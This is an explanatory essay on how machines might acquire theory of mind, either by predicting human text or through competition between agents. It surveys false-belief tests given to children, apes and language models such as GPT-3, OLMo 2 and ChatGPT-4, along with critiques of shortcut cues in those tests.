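# Machine theory of mind from human text and from competition between agents

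## Theory of mind and two ways a machine could acquire it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. A driver uses it when she slows down for a man at the kerb who is looking at his phone, because she infers that he wants to cross and has not noticed her car. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes since the 1970s and in children since the 1980s, and computer scientists now test for it in machines.

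A machine could acquire theory of mind in at least two ways. A language model learns to predict text written by people with theory of mind, so a model that predicts it well may end up reproducing some of their reasoning about one another. An agent that plays games for a score may acquire it through competition, because it scores better against opponents who keep changing their behaviour if it can anticipate them. The two kinds of training might produce the same skill or only similar test results, and they might leave the machine with different motives.

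### What the term means

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in their work on chimpanzees. They defined an individual as having a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences yield predictions of what others will do. They set aside whether a chimpanzee's theory was accurate or complete.

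Premack and Woodruff showed their chimpanzee, Sarah, thirty-second videotapes of a man trying to get bananas he could not reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she understood what the man wanted, but they also considered explanations that credited her with less. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or picking what she would have done in his place.

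*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) describes a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others saw in evidence of this kind. Suppose an animal knows there is chocolate in a basket and expects a hungry companion to look there. It may have attributed a belief to the companion, or it may just have noticed where the chocolate is and assumed that hungry animals go to food. Both lines of thought lead to the same prediction unless the companion's belief is false.

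### The Sally-Anne task and its control

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a test for children in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it two years later. In their version, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket. This is called a false-belief task because the child has to predict what someone will think or do when their belief no longer matches the facts.

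The true-belief control keeps the story the same except that Sally sees Anne move the chocolate, so the right answer is now the box. In many versions Sally still leaves the room at some point. Comparing three ways of answering shows why this detail matters.

| Way of answering | Anne moves the chocolate while Sally is away | Sally watches the move, then leaves and returns |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what Sally believes | basket (right) | box (right) |
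| Name the place where the chocolate is | box (wrong) | box (right) |
| Assume that anyone who left will look in the wrong place | basket (right) | basket (wrong) |

A child who considers only the state of the world passes the control but fails the false-belief task, so the false-belief task can distinguish tracking a mind from tracking the world. But the rule in the bottom row passes the false-belief task too. That rule is a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives the right answer without tracking anyone's mental state. Both versions are needed because only the control detects this second error.

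Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, explain that researchers first added the control to check that three-year-olds who failed the false-belief task could follow the story. Three-year-olds typically pass the control and fail the false-belief version. Children begin to pass the spoken false-belief task at around four. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development*, pooled 178 studies whose results had seemed contradictory and found that most of them fit a regular pattern once they accounted for age, country and details of the task.

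Between about four and seven, many children who pass the false-belief task start to fail the control, and they do not pass both until they are eight to ten. Some psychologists infer that the younger ones never understood belief and were relying on a rule like the one in the bottom row. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür suspected that the control question confused children because it was so trivial that they looked for a catch. They ran seven experiments with children aged four to seven. The failures disappeared in a game without spoken questions, and under some conditions when the experimenter warned that a few questions were meant for much younger children. They persisted when someone who did not know the facts asked the question, although this should have made it sound more natural. On balance, the results suggest that the question confused children, not that they lacked the concept of belief, so a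 wrong answer on the control has more than one possible cause.

Bloom and German argue more broadly that the task requires memory, attention and a precise understanding of the question, so a child can fail it for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. Three-year-olds also fail a version that uses an outdated photograph instead of an outdated belief. Children who fail the task can still show some theory of mind. In one experiment, two-year-olds asking a parent for help in reaching a toy were more likely to name it and point to its location if the parent had not seen where it went. Bloom and German still consider success informative, as it would be for a two-year-old. But a language model's training text may include the Sally-Anne story many times, so the model's success needs more scrutiny before it counts as equally strong evidence.

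Theory of mind also consists of several abilities. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work since Premack and Woodruff and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs. Later eye-tracking experiments suggest that apes do understand false beliefs, though researchers still disagree about those experiments.

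### Orders of theory of mind

The order of a piece of reasoning is the number of minds nested inside it.

- First order: Sally thinks that the chocolate is in the basket.
- Second order: Anne thinks that Sally thinks that the chocolate is in the basket.
- Third order: Sally suspects that Anne thinks that Sally thinks that the chocolate is in the basket.

The series can logically continue forever, but Premack and Woodruff estimate that people become uncomfortable with it at about four steps. Higher orders matter most where someone has a reason to mislead. A penalty taker who plans to shoot right does better if the goalkeeper expects a shot to the left, and a goalkeeper who realizes that the kicker is counting on this can dive the other way.

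### How training works

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they take an enormous body of text, much of it written by people, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If a story continues with "basket" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. If the probability was 0.9, it is about 0.1. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats the process across the whole body of text without anyone having to mark which passages concern beliefs.

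Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Some of it uses examples of good replies, which the model learns to predict with the same arithmetic as before. The rest uses reward. The model produces a reply, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Learning from scores is called reinforcement learning, and it is older than language models. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that brought less. Training becomes less stable when the reward also depends on other agents that are learning. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent plays rock too often, its opponent learns to play paper more often, and rock then brings less reward.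 Engineers often supply such opponents through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself.

Evolution by reproduction can have a similar effect on creatures that learn nothing during their lives. Suppose a strategy has a share *x* of a population and earns a payoff *f*, while the average payoff is *f̄*. If numbers of offspring are proportional to payoffs, the strategy's share in the next generation is *x* · *f* / *f̄*. For example, a strategy with a 10 per cent share and a payoff 1.2 times the average will grow to 12 per cent. Reinforcement learning applies the same logic to actions, making an agent more likely to repeat those that earn more than its usual reward. When payoffs come from encounters with others, the results of those encounters determine which behaviour persists in both processes.

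Evolution changes the make-up of a population, though any one member may behave the same way from birth to death. Reinforcement learning changes a single agent. It can also use finer information, because an algorithm can often trace a reward back to particular moves, whereas natural selection depends only on how many offspring survive. Engineers choose the reward in reinforcement learning, and researchers who simulate evolution likewise set the payoffs, but nobody chose reproduction as the criterion for natural selection in animals.

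### The two routes, and what falls outside them

In the imitation route, a machine acquires theory of mind by learning to predict text written by people. In the selection route, it acquires theory of mind because the payoffs earned against other adapting agents determine which behaviour is kept or strengthened. This selection can come from evolution or reinforcement learning.

The second definition requires the other agents to adapt, because a player can beat a fixed opponent by memorising its habits. It also requires the payoffs to depend on what those agents do. The payoffs need not be opposed, because two bargainers who can both gain from a deal still have to anticipate each other.

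Many current systems combine the two routes. If developers pretrain a language model and then train it by self-play in a bargaining game, its final skill comes from both stages. Only the change in skill during self-play can count as evidence about selection.

Most reward in post-training comes from a grader, such as a person who rates replies or a program that checks whether code runs. Unlike a rival, a grader gains nothing by outguessing the model and does not usually change tactics to defeat it. Reward from human raters may still favour some theory of mind, since a reply that suits what the rater believes and likes will tend to score well. But this is pressure to read an audience, which does not meet the definition of the selection route, so results from models trained this way provide little evidence about competition.

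*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a DeepMind system that used neither route. The system, a neural network called ToMnet, learned to predict what simple software agents would do from records of their movements around a grid with walls and coloured objects. One part of the network condensed an agent's past episodes into a summary of its character. Another summarised the episode in progress, and a third used both summaries to make the prediction.

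The researchers then recreated the Sally-Anne story on the grid. Each agent saw only a five-by-five window around itself and had to visit a marked square before returning for its favourite object. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. In the true-belief control, the swap happened in view, and the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the old location. When the swap happened out of view, the agent's behaviour did not change. The ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including swaps that the agent missed, and it predicted both patterns.

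A network might manage this with the rule of thumb that distant changes do not affect an agent's next step. A single fixed distance would not have been enough, though, because Rabinowitz and colleagues mixed agents with different fields of view. The ToMnet inferred from each agent's past behaviour how far it could see, and adjusted its predictions. It did not learn a sharp boundary, and it somewhat overestimated how much distant changes mattered. In a further experiment, the researchers also trained the network on the agents' own reports of where they believed the objects were, and it learned to predict these beliefs too. They doubted that this step would scale, since observers outside a laboratory seldom have such reports.

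The ToMnet's training data contained no human text, and the agents it observed each acted alone in a maze, so it had no reasoning about minds to copy. The agents also did not react to the network or compete with it. Rabinowitz and colleagues showed that learning to predict behaviour can be enough to produce something like false-belief understanding in a very small world.

### Capacity, use and motive

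The ToMnet never acted on its predictions, so it had a capacity it did not use. The same can be true of people. A negotiator and a nurse might be equally good at reading faces, and each might see that a man who says he is in no hurry is hiding his fear. The negotiator holds out for a better price, while the nurse slows down and explains what will happen next. They have the same capacity, since both would give the same answer if asked what the man feels. Both also use it, because what they infer changes what they do. A tired colleague might notice the fear just as clearly and carry on as before.

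The two differ in motive, a stable tendency to bring about some kind of outcome across situations. One meeting is not enough to establish a person's motive. The nurse may be kind only while a supervisor is in the room, and the negotiator may be gentle with everyone except the other side in a deal. A motive is also different from a payoff, which is the score that a game or training environment gives an agent. The agent need not aim at that score, and a program trained by reinforcement learning to win at cards might have no tendency to seek victory anywhere else.

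Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems with Sarah's favourite trainer, Keith, and again with a man they called Bill, for whom she showed no affection. She could choose a photograph of a solution or of a failure, usually a mishap such as the man lying under cement blocks. She chose the solution eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill. In a later test with Bill that controlled for the appeal of the pictures, she chose a bad outcome ten times out of twelve, and nine of those ten matched the problem on the tape. She may have wanted Bill to fail, or she may have thought him less able, which Premack and Woodruff considered less likely. They also warned that an animal that picks a picture of an accident would not necessarily cause one.

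## How predicting human text can teach reasoning about minds

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model can learn how beliefs and goals shape language, because a model that works out a writer's state of mind will predict the writer's next words more accurately. Critics have often inferred that it cannot, because during pretraining the model sees what people wrote but not what they believed or wanted while writing.

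### The prediction-error argument

The argument has three premises.

- What people write depends on what they believe and want.
- A model that infers those beliefs and desires from the words so far can predict the next words with less error.
- Training keeps whatever reduces error.

Together they imply that pretraining should push a model towards inferring mental states.

Andreas expresses the dependence of text on minds as a chain of probabilities. A writer has beliefs *B* and desires *D*, forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and produces an utterance *U*. The model sees only the utterances, whose distribution is

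*p*(*U*) = Σ *p*(*B*, *D*) · *p*(*I* | *B*, *D*) · *p*(*U* | *I*),

where the sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. An ideal predictor would weight each state of mind by how well it explains the words so far, and then average over what a writer in each state would put next. Andreas gives the example of a text that offers the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so common phrases are a poor guide to the rest of the sentence. A model will do better if it can predict what else such a person would believe.

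Andreas tried the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten propositions from a single unidentified author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the next token and then had it write new articles. About a third of these fitted each kind of author. From the network's internal state halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. The network had to infer this to predict the rest of the article.

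Something similar happened with real text in 2017, when Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. As Andreas recounts, one unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it agreed 92 per cent of the time with ratings the network had never seen.

Liking a product is much simpler than having a false belief about where the chocolate is. These experiments also concern authors, whereas Sally is a character. The story's author knows that the chocolate is in the box, so a model that inferred only the author's beliefs would wrongly predict that Sally will look there. The model has to infer what the author thinks Sally believes.

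Andreas extends the argument to people mentioned in a text, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. In one story, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 generated a continuation in which Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as never having seen the demonstration before, Pat expected the ball to land first in the continuation. Andreas claims only that the models of 2022 represented narrow parts of beliefs and desires, not that they had a general grasp of them.

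### What a model saves by tracking a belief

A simple calculation shows how strong the pressure from prediction error could be. Suppose a model reads many stories in which someone moves an object from a basket to a box. In half of them the owner is away, and in the other half she sees the move. Each story ends with the place where she looks for the object. A model that ignores who saw the move can do no better than give each place a probability of 0.5. Its prediction error on the location word is then −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit.

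Now suppose that a model works out what the owner saw and gives a probability of 0.95 to the place that fits her belief. Characters sometimes guess and authors sometimes slip, so let the stories bear the model out 95 per cent of the time. It pays −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 bits, when it is right and −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits, when it is wrong. The average is

0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits,

so tracking the owner's belief saves about 0.71 bits per story.

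But a model could reach the same error of 0.29 bits without tracking anything. If the word "left" appears in every story where the owner is away and in none where she stays, the model can predict the basket after "left" and the box otherwise. Low error alone therefore does not show whether a model has learned to track anything or only to use the word "left".

A few awkward stories would distinguish the "left" rule from real belief tracking, though the incentive to learn the difference might be small. Suppose that in one story in a hundred the owner watches the move and then leaves. A model using the "left" rule would have a loss of about 4.11 bits on the location word in that story instead of 0.29. Averaged over all the stories, the extra loss is less than 0.04 bits. Learning the rule would thus reduce the average loss by about 0.71 bits, and replacing it with real belief tracking would reduce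 the loss by at most another 0.04.

Real text is more varied than this. A character may be ignorant because a letter never arrived, a door was shut or a friend lied, and no single word marks all these cases. A model with limited capacity might do better with one general way of keeping track of who knows what than with hundreds of separate rules. But training may not find this general method. Andreas points out that programs that try to infer hidden grammatical structure from raw text often settle on the wrong structure, and that a few labelled examples help them a lot. A language model gets almost no labelled examples of what people believe.

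### Language and false beliefs in people

Human development is a partial precedent for learning about minds from language. Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, and many of these children acquire language several years late. They are also late to understand false beliefs, according to the research that de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) review in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*. The delay appears even in tasks that use very few words, so trouble following the story is not its only cause. In one study, deaf children matched their hearing peers in deception games and self-control tests but lagged behind on false beliefs.

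De Villiers and de Villiers think that sentences containing a false clause inside a true statement are especially useful because they give a child a way to represent a false belief. For example, "Anna thought he was playing in the garden" can be true even if he was asleep in bed. In their study of 258 preschool children in Texas and Florida, understanding such sentences was the main direct predictor of false-belief scores at the end of the school year. Vocabulary and self-control contributed less directly. The study was observational, so it cannot establish causation, but teaching children these sentences has improved their false-belief scores in experiments.

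Some evidence that language helps people understand false beliefs comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children at a special school in Managua began to create a new sign language around 1980. The first group had no existing language to learn from, and later groups learned a richer version from them. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested signers with a task that needed little language. According to Scientific American, participants saw pictures in which one boy moves a toy while another is out of the room, then chose a final picture showing where the returning boy would look. Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and did not show false-belief understanding. Over the next two years, some of them developed their language further, and their scores rose too. Because these adults already had decades of social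 experience, Pyers and Senghas concluded that language added something that experience had not.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never joined a signing community. These adults, known as homesigners, communicate with their families through gestures they invented themselves. A plate of fake biscuits and a matchbox with a key inside fooled each participant, who then had to predict what a newcomer would choose. All four could say what another person saw from the other side of a table, but none predicted the newcomer's mistakes.

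The comparison groups make the result harder to interpret. Three of six signers from the first Nicaraguan group passed the biscuit task, but only four of eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish since birth and had little or no schooling passed it. One signer and three Spanish speakers passed the matchbox task. Either full access to a language is not enough, or the tasks also depend on skills learned at school. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* also describes a study in which deaf young adults lagged behind hearing peers on more advanced tasks, regardless of their ability in sign language. Overall, the evidence suggests that language helps people learn to reason about minds, but the people in these studies could also see, act and live with others, while a language model in pretraining has only text.

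### Does culture teach mind reading?

Heyes and Frith (2014), in *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, compare reading minds with reading print. Literate adults have an area of cortex devoted to written words, though nobody inherits literacy genetically. Heyes and Frith propose that infants start with mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about behaviour, while each generation teaches the next to reason explicitly about minds through verbal instruction. If they are right, much of what a child has to learn about minds is in what people say, and some of it should also be in what they write.

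The commentary *How is mindreading really like reading (2019)* argues that minds, unlike print, offer no signs to decode, and that the hard part of reading them is knowing which of countless possible inferences are relevant. Culture may therefore work as an apprenticeship in thinking like a mind reader. On this account, novels, letters and gossip would be good training data for a language model, because they contain many inferences that people thought worth making.

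Nativists hold that the basic ability to attribute beliefs is part of human biology. In *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Strickland and Jacob note that nobody has found a culture whose healthy adults lack this ability, and that children receive laborious lessons in spelling but not in attributing beliefs. They also cite experiments in which infants look longer when a character acts against a belief it should have formed. That evidence has weakened, because de Villiers and de Villiers report that many laboratories have failed to repeat such results.

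Strickland and Jacob's most interesting objection is that the cultural account is circular. They argue that a pupil can learn from a teacher only by recognising that the teacher means to convey something, which already takes mind reading. In the discussion below their essay, the anthropologist Dan Sperber added that nobody has explained how a creature that can't represent other people's representations could learn to. Heyes replied that animals and people often learn from others without grasping any intention to teach, and that mind reading and language could develop in small steps that support each other.

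Pretraining bears on this dispute because it adjusts a model's parameters by arithmetic and does not require the model to recognise that a writer means to inform anyone. If a model learns to track beliefs this way, a learner can in principle acquire mind reading from communication without already having it. Children might still learn it differently. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that children hear roughly 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten, whereas GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion. Biology or living among people may help children learn from so many fewer words.

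### Forty-one models and 192 passages

Trott and colleagues wanted to know how much exposure to language could explain false-belief reasoning. They wrote 192 passages, 16 versions each of 12 new stories, so that the test items could not have been in GPT-3's training data. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. In the false-belief version, Sean is in the kitchen when she moves it. In the true-belief control, he watches her move it and then goes to the kitchen. Because he leaves the room in both versions, a model that assumed anyone who left had a false belief would get the control wrong. The researchers also balanced the order in which the passages mention the two locations.

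Each passage stops just before the location, after either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The model's answer is whichever location it gives the higher probability. Always naming the book's real location, or always naming its original one, would score 50 per cent. GPT-3 scored 74.5 per cent.

People scored 82.7 per cent, but this figure leaves out almost half of the 1,156 participants, most of them because they could not say where the object had started or ended up. With everyone included, the score was 55.8 per cent. Trott and colleagues argue that many of the excluded participants had not read attentively, since most of their wrong answers to the checking questions named neither place. The exclusions make sense for measuring what attentive readers can do, but the gap between people and GPT-3 depends on them.

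After pretraining, this version of GPT-3 was also trained to follow instructions. In a follow-up where the models produced the missing word themselves, it scored 73.4 per cent, while the largest version with only pretraining scored 60.4 per cent. The original result therefore could not show how much next-word prediction achieves by itself.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They counted a model as sensitive to what a character knows if its probabilities shifted reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move. Fourteen models met this standard. Average accuracy across all 41 was only 56.4 per cent, and the best again reached 74.5 per cent. The top scorers were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, including one without instruction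 training. That version's result is good evidence that learning to imitate human text can produce some sensitivity to beliefs, since its training contained no opponents and no reward.

Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training had a clear effect once the researchers controlled for size. But the trend was uneven. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored higher than the version with 32 billion, and seven further models, most with around 70 billion, scored between 57.8 and 73.4 per cent. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew.

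Trott and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities could fully account for people's answers. If they could, adding whether the character had seen the move would not improve a prediction of those answers based on the probabilities. It improved the prediction a great deal for every model, so human performance depends on something beyond what these models extract from text.

The result was different for the wording of the final sentence. People were more inclined to name the original location after "thinks" than after "goes to get", regardless of what the character had seen. Most models showed the same bias, and the size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' effects. English speakers tend to say "she thinks it's in the box" when they are unsure or know better, and "she knows" when they agree. Text alone can teach this association between a word and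 a mistaken belief. Working out who saw what requires keeping track of the scene as it changes, which may be harder to learn from text.

### Where the word "thinks" misleads

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same passages. Larger models did better on false-belief passages but worse on the true-belief control, a serious weakness that overall accuracy doesn't show. The pattern is clearest in OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data and many snapshots from its training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of the main pretraining stage.

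| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 | 52 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 | 57 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 | 64 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 | 73 |

After "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model almost always named the object's real location, so it passed every control and failed nearly every false-belief passage. The 13-billion model usually named the original location after "thinks", even when the character had just watched someone empty it. A model could produce either pattern without any idea of what the character believes. The 32-billion model did better after "goes to get", with 83 per cent on false beliefs and 75 per cent on the control. Neither always picking the original location nor always picking the real one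 could produce both scores. Yet after "thinks", the same model failed about two thirds of the controls.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the OLMo 2 training data for the test passages and found none, so the model had not memorised the answers. It had probably read many stories of the Sally-Anne type, in which the character is usually wrong. They suggest the model learned to associate the format, and the word "thinks", with mistaken beliefs. They also shifted one model's answers in the expected direction by adding or removing an internal signal linked to "thinks". Even the good scores after "goes to get" might come from a subtler shortcut, such as relying on words like "watches".

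Trott and colleagues recommend varying the cues in these tests, as the philosopher Marta Halina proposed for research on animals. An ape that treats closed eyes, a turned head and a solid barrier alike probably groups them as ways of not seeing, because they have little else in common. Likewise, a language model that answers correctly when stories convey a character's ignorance in various ways is less likely to be relying on a single word.

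The snapshots also show that sensitivity to beliefs came late. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters scored over 80 per cent on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training, but took at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. Its grammar scores then held steady, while its scores on beliefs kept fluctuating. This roughly fits the prediction-error argument, since grammar affects nearly every token and a false belief affects very few.

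Post-training had mixed effects. One hypothesis was that instruction training would work like the social pressure on people to cooperate in conversation, because it favours replies that fit the user's point of view. Models with this training improved overall and made up part of the drop in scores on false-belief passages without "thinks". Models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning also scored higher overall than pretrained ones, but the wording of the final sentence affected them even more. Post-training lowered the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's scores on the true-belief control. These changes are not evidence about the selection route, because the training involved no adapting opponents.

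### What small models show about larger ones

These experiments show that next-word prediction can produce some sensitivity to what a character knows, and that a model with this sensitivity can still make errors that no attentive reader would. They do not establish an upper limit for the most capable models. Trott and colleagues left out closed commercial models and thought it plausible that these would do better. Larger commercial models have matched adults on some theory-of-mind tests.

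Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored every model on the probability of a single location word, so models with reasoning training could not work through the story before answering, as they normally would. Their low scores measure only their immediate predictions, and they may do much better when they can reason first.

Extrapolating the trend to larger models would be just as risky. At eight points for each tenfold increase in parameters, a model a hundred times larger would gain 16 points. But the trend comes from averages in which false-belief scores rose while true-belief scores fell, and a larger model could either continue that pattern or learn to handle both kinds of task.

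A high score from a frontier model would also be harder to interpret. Its developers seldom publish the training text, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains the test stories. They also put the model through long stages of post-training, and it is hard to tell how much these contribute to the score. Trott and colleagues chose less capable models partly for these reasons. OLMo 2 is worse at reasoning about minds than the best commercial systems, but researchers can trace more of its behavior to its training text.

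## What false-belief test scores of language models show

Most claims that language models have theory of mind rest on tests first written for children. In early 2023, Kosinski reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that OpenAI's newest models passed false-belief tasks that older ones had failed. He argued that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills. Critics replied within weeks, and the dispute continues.

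When a six-year-old passes a false-belief test, psychologists usually infer that she understands false beliefs. Drawing the same conclusion about a language model requires four premises.

- The items are new to the model, so it cannot be recalling the answers.
- The controls exclude shortcuts.
- The success survives small changes to the story.
- Passing means the same for a model as for a child.

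### Forty tasks and their controls

Half of Kosinski's tasks followed the Sally-Anne pattern, and the other half used a container with a misleading label. In one task of the second kind, a bag holds popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label without opening it. The model then completes two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, which checks whether the model has followed the story. In the other, she calls a friend to describe the bag, and the right answer is that it is full of chocolate.

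Each task had three true-belief controls. In those for the popcorn task, Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains and she believes it. Kosinski also reversed every story by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate. This made eight scenarios with two sentences to complete in each, and a model had to complete all sixteen correctly to solve the task. A model choosing between the two words at random would solve the task about once in 65,000 attempts, and a model that always treated Sam's belief as false would fail the controls.

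The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the forty tasks. It did better on the misleading-label tasks (90 per cent) than on the Sally-Anne stories (60 per cent). ChatGPT-3.5 and the best version of GPT-3 each solved 20 per cent, and the smallest and oldest models solved none.

The controls greatly lowered the scores of the weaker models. GPT-3 solved 90 per cent of the tasks in an early version of the study, 60 per cent after Kosinski revised the stories on his reviewers' advice, and 20 per cent after he added the controls. GPT-3 could not also answer correctly about a character who knew the truth in two thirds of the tasks it had still been passing after the revision. ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95 to 75 per cent over the same changes.

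ChatGPT-4's score of 75 per cent is the share of tasks in which it completed every sentence correctly, so its share of wrong answers could be much lower than a quarter. If errors were independent, a model that completed 98 per cent of the sentences correctly would solve only about 72 per cent of the tasks. Kosinski also marked some defensible answers as wrong, such as one in which a detective expects a container to hold "valuable evidence", because the answer key allowed only bullets or pills.

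Kosinski equated the 75 per cent with the performance of six-year-olds, using the averages from the meta-analysis of 178 studies. The comparison is loose, because those children did not have to get sixteen answers right to earn one point. Many children between four and seven also fail the true-belief control, so six-year-olds might score well below 75 per cent under Kosinski's rules. Max van Duijn and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, giving the same tests to 11 models and 73 children aged seven to ten. Most of the models, all from 2023 or earlier, did worse than the children on some of the tests.

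### New wording and familiar plots

A model's training data may include a test item and its answer, which researchers call contamination. A research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote his stories in August 2021. The models' training data ended at about the same time, so the data are unlikely to include the stories' wording.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked for contamination by testing models on published false-belief items and on new ones with the same logic but different content. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 had perfect or nearly perfect scores on both. A model that had only memorised the published items would have done worse on the new ones, so the first premise is fairly well supported for these models.

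But the newly worded stories still had a familiar plot, and the models had probably read many stories of the Sally-Anne type. Kosinski accepts this and makes it part of his argument. He thinks models could acquire theory of mind by reading about characters with false beliefs, much as children seem to learn from stories and from people around them. This is a fair reply, since models on the imitation route are supposed to learn from such stories, but it leaves open how much they learned. A model might have learned that a character's view of the world depends on what she has seen and heard, or only how this type of story ends. Stories that break the usual pattern can help to distinguish the two.

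Test items also become less useful over time. Kosinski and his critics put theirs online, where developers can collect them to train new models. A score that was good evidence in 2023 may therefore be weak evidence for a model released in 2026 and tested on the same items.

### When the bag is transparent

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman made eight small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label should not fool her. In another she cannot read, so she learns nothing from the label, and in a third she filled the bag and wrote the label herself, so she already knows what is inside. In other versions the object is *on* a container instead of *in* it, so anyone who walks in can see where it is, or the question is about the person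 who moved the object. The best version of GPT-3 failed on all eight.

Kosinski replied that eight examples selected by a critic cannot show how often a model fails. He also argued that no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent, just as no number of white swans can prove that there are no black ones. He added that a failure may have some other cause, as when disadvantaged children failed an intelligence test item because they did not know what a regatta was. Similarly, GPT-3 might track beliefs but not understand transparency.

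His point about selection is good, and later researchers responded by testing many more altered stories. His point about swans is weaker. Nobody can prove that GPT-3 had no trace of the ability, but the dispute was over whether high scores are good evidence for it. They are poor evidence when a model usually answers "chocolate" whether or not Sam can see the popcorn. A researcher could test the regatta argument by asking the model what someone sees when she looks at a transparent bag of popcorn. If it answers "popcorn" but still predicts that Sam will tell her friend about chocolate, ignorance of transparency doesn't explain the error.

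Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, ran a broader set of stress tests on language models. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for small movements people made when he had tapped his hoof the right number of times. Shapira and colleagues found that the models had some ability to reason about minds, but that this ability was far from robust, and they attributed part of the models' success to similarly shallow cues.

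PNAS published the final version of Kosinski's study in late 2024. In a letter to the same journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) took up the comparison with animals. They recalled Morgan's Canon, a principle in animal psychology that favours explaining behaviour by simpler mental processes where possible. They noted that the principle may lack justification, but also that researchers can be too quick to overlook simple associations. Kosinski's controls had excluded some simple rules, but Pang and colleagues wanted him to test other explanations, such as associative learning, and to draw on several kinds of evidence, as psychologists do with animals and young children.

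Associative learning is harder to separate from theory of mind in a language model than in an ape, because everything a model learns about minds in pretraining begins as an association between words and contexts. It is more useful to ask how general the association is. If it links the word "label" with a mistaken belief, it will fail when the character cannot read. A more general association, between beliefs and whatever a character has seen, heard or done, would work in nearly all of Ullman's stories, and it would be hard to say how it fell short of theory of mind.

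### People also fail some altered stories

Ullman's argument assumes that people, who have theory of mind, would still pass the tests after his changes to the stories. Strachan and colleagues tested this with 757 participants. They confirmed that GPT models did badly on the altered stories, but people also failed on half of the changes.

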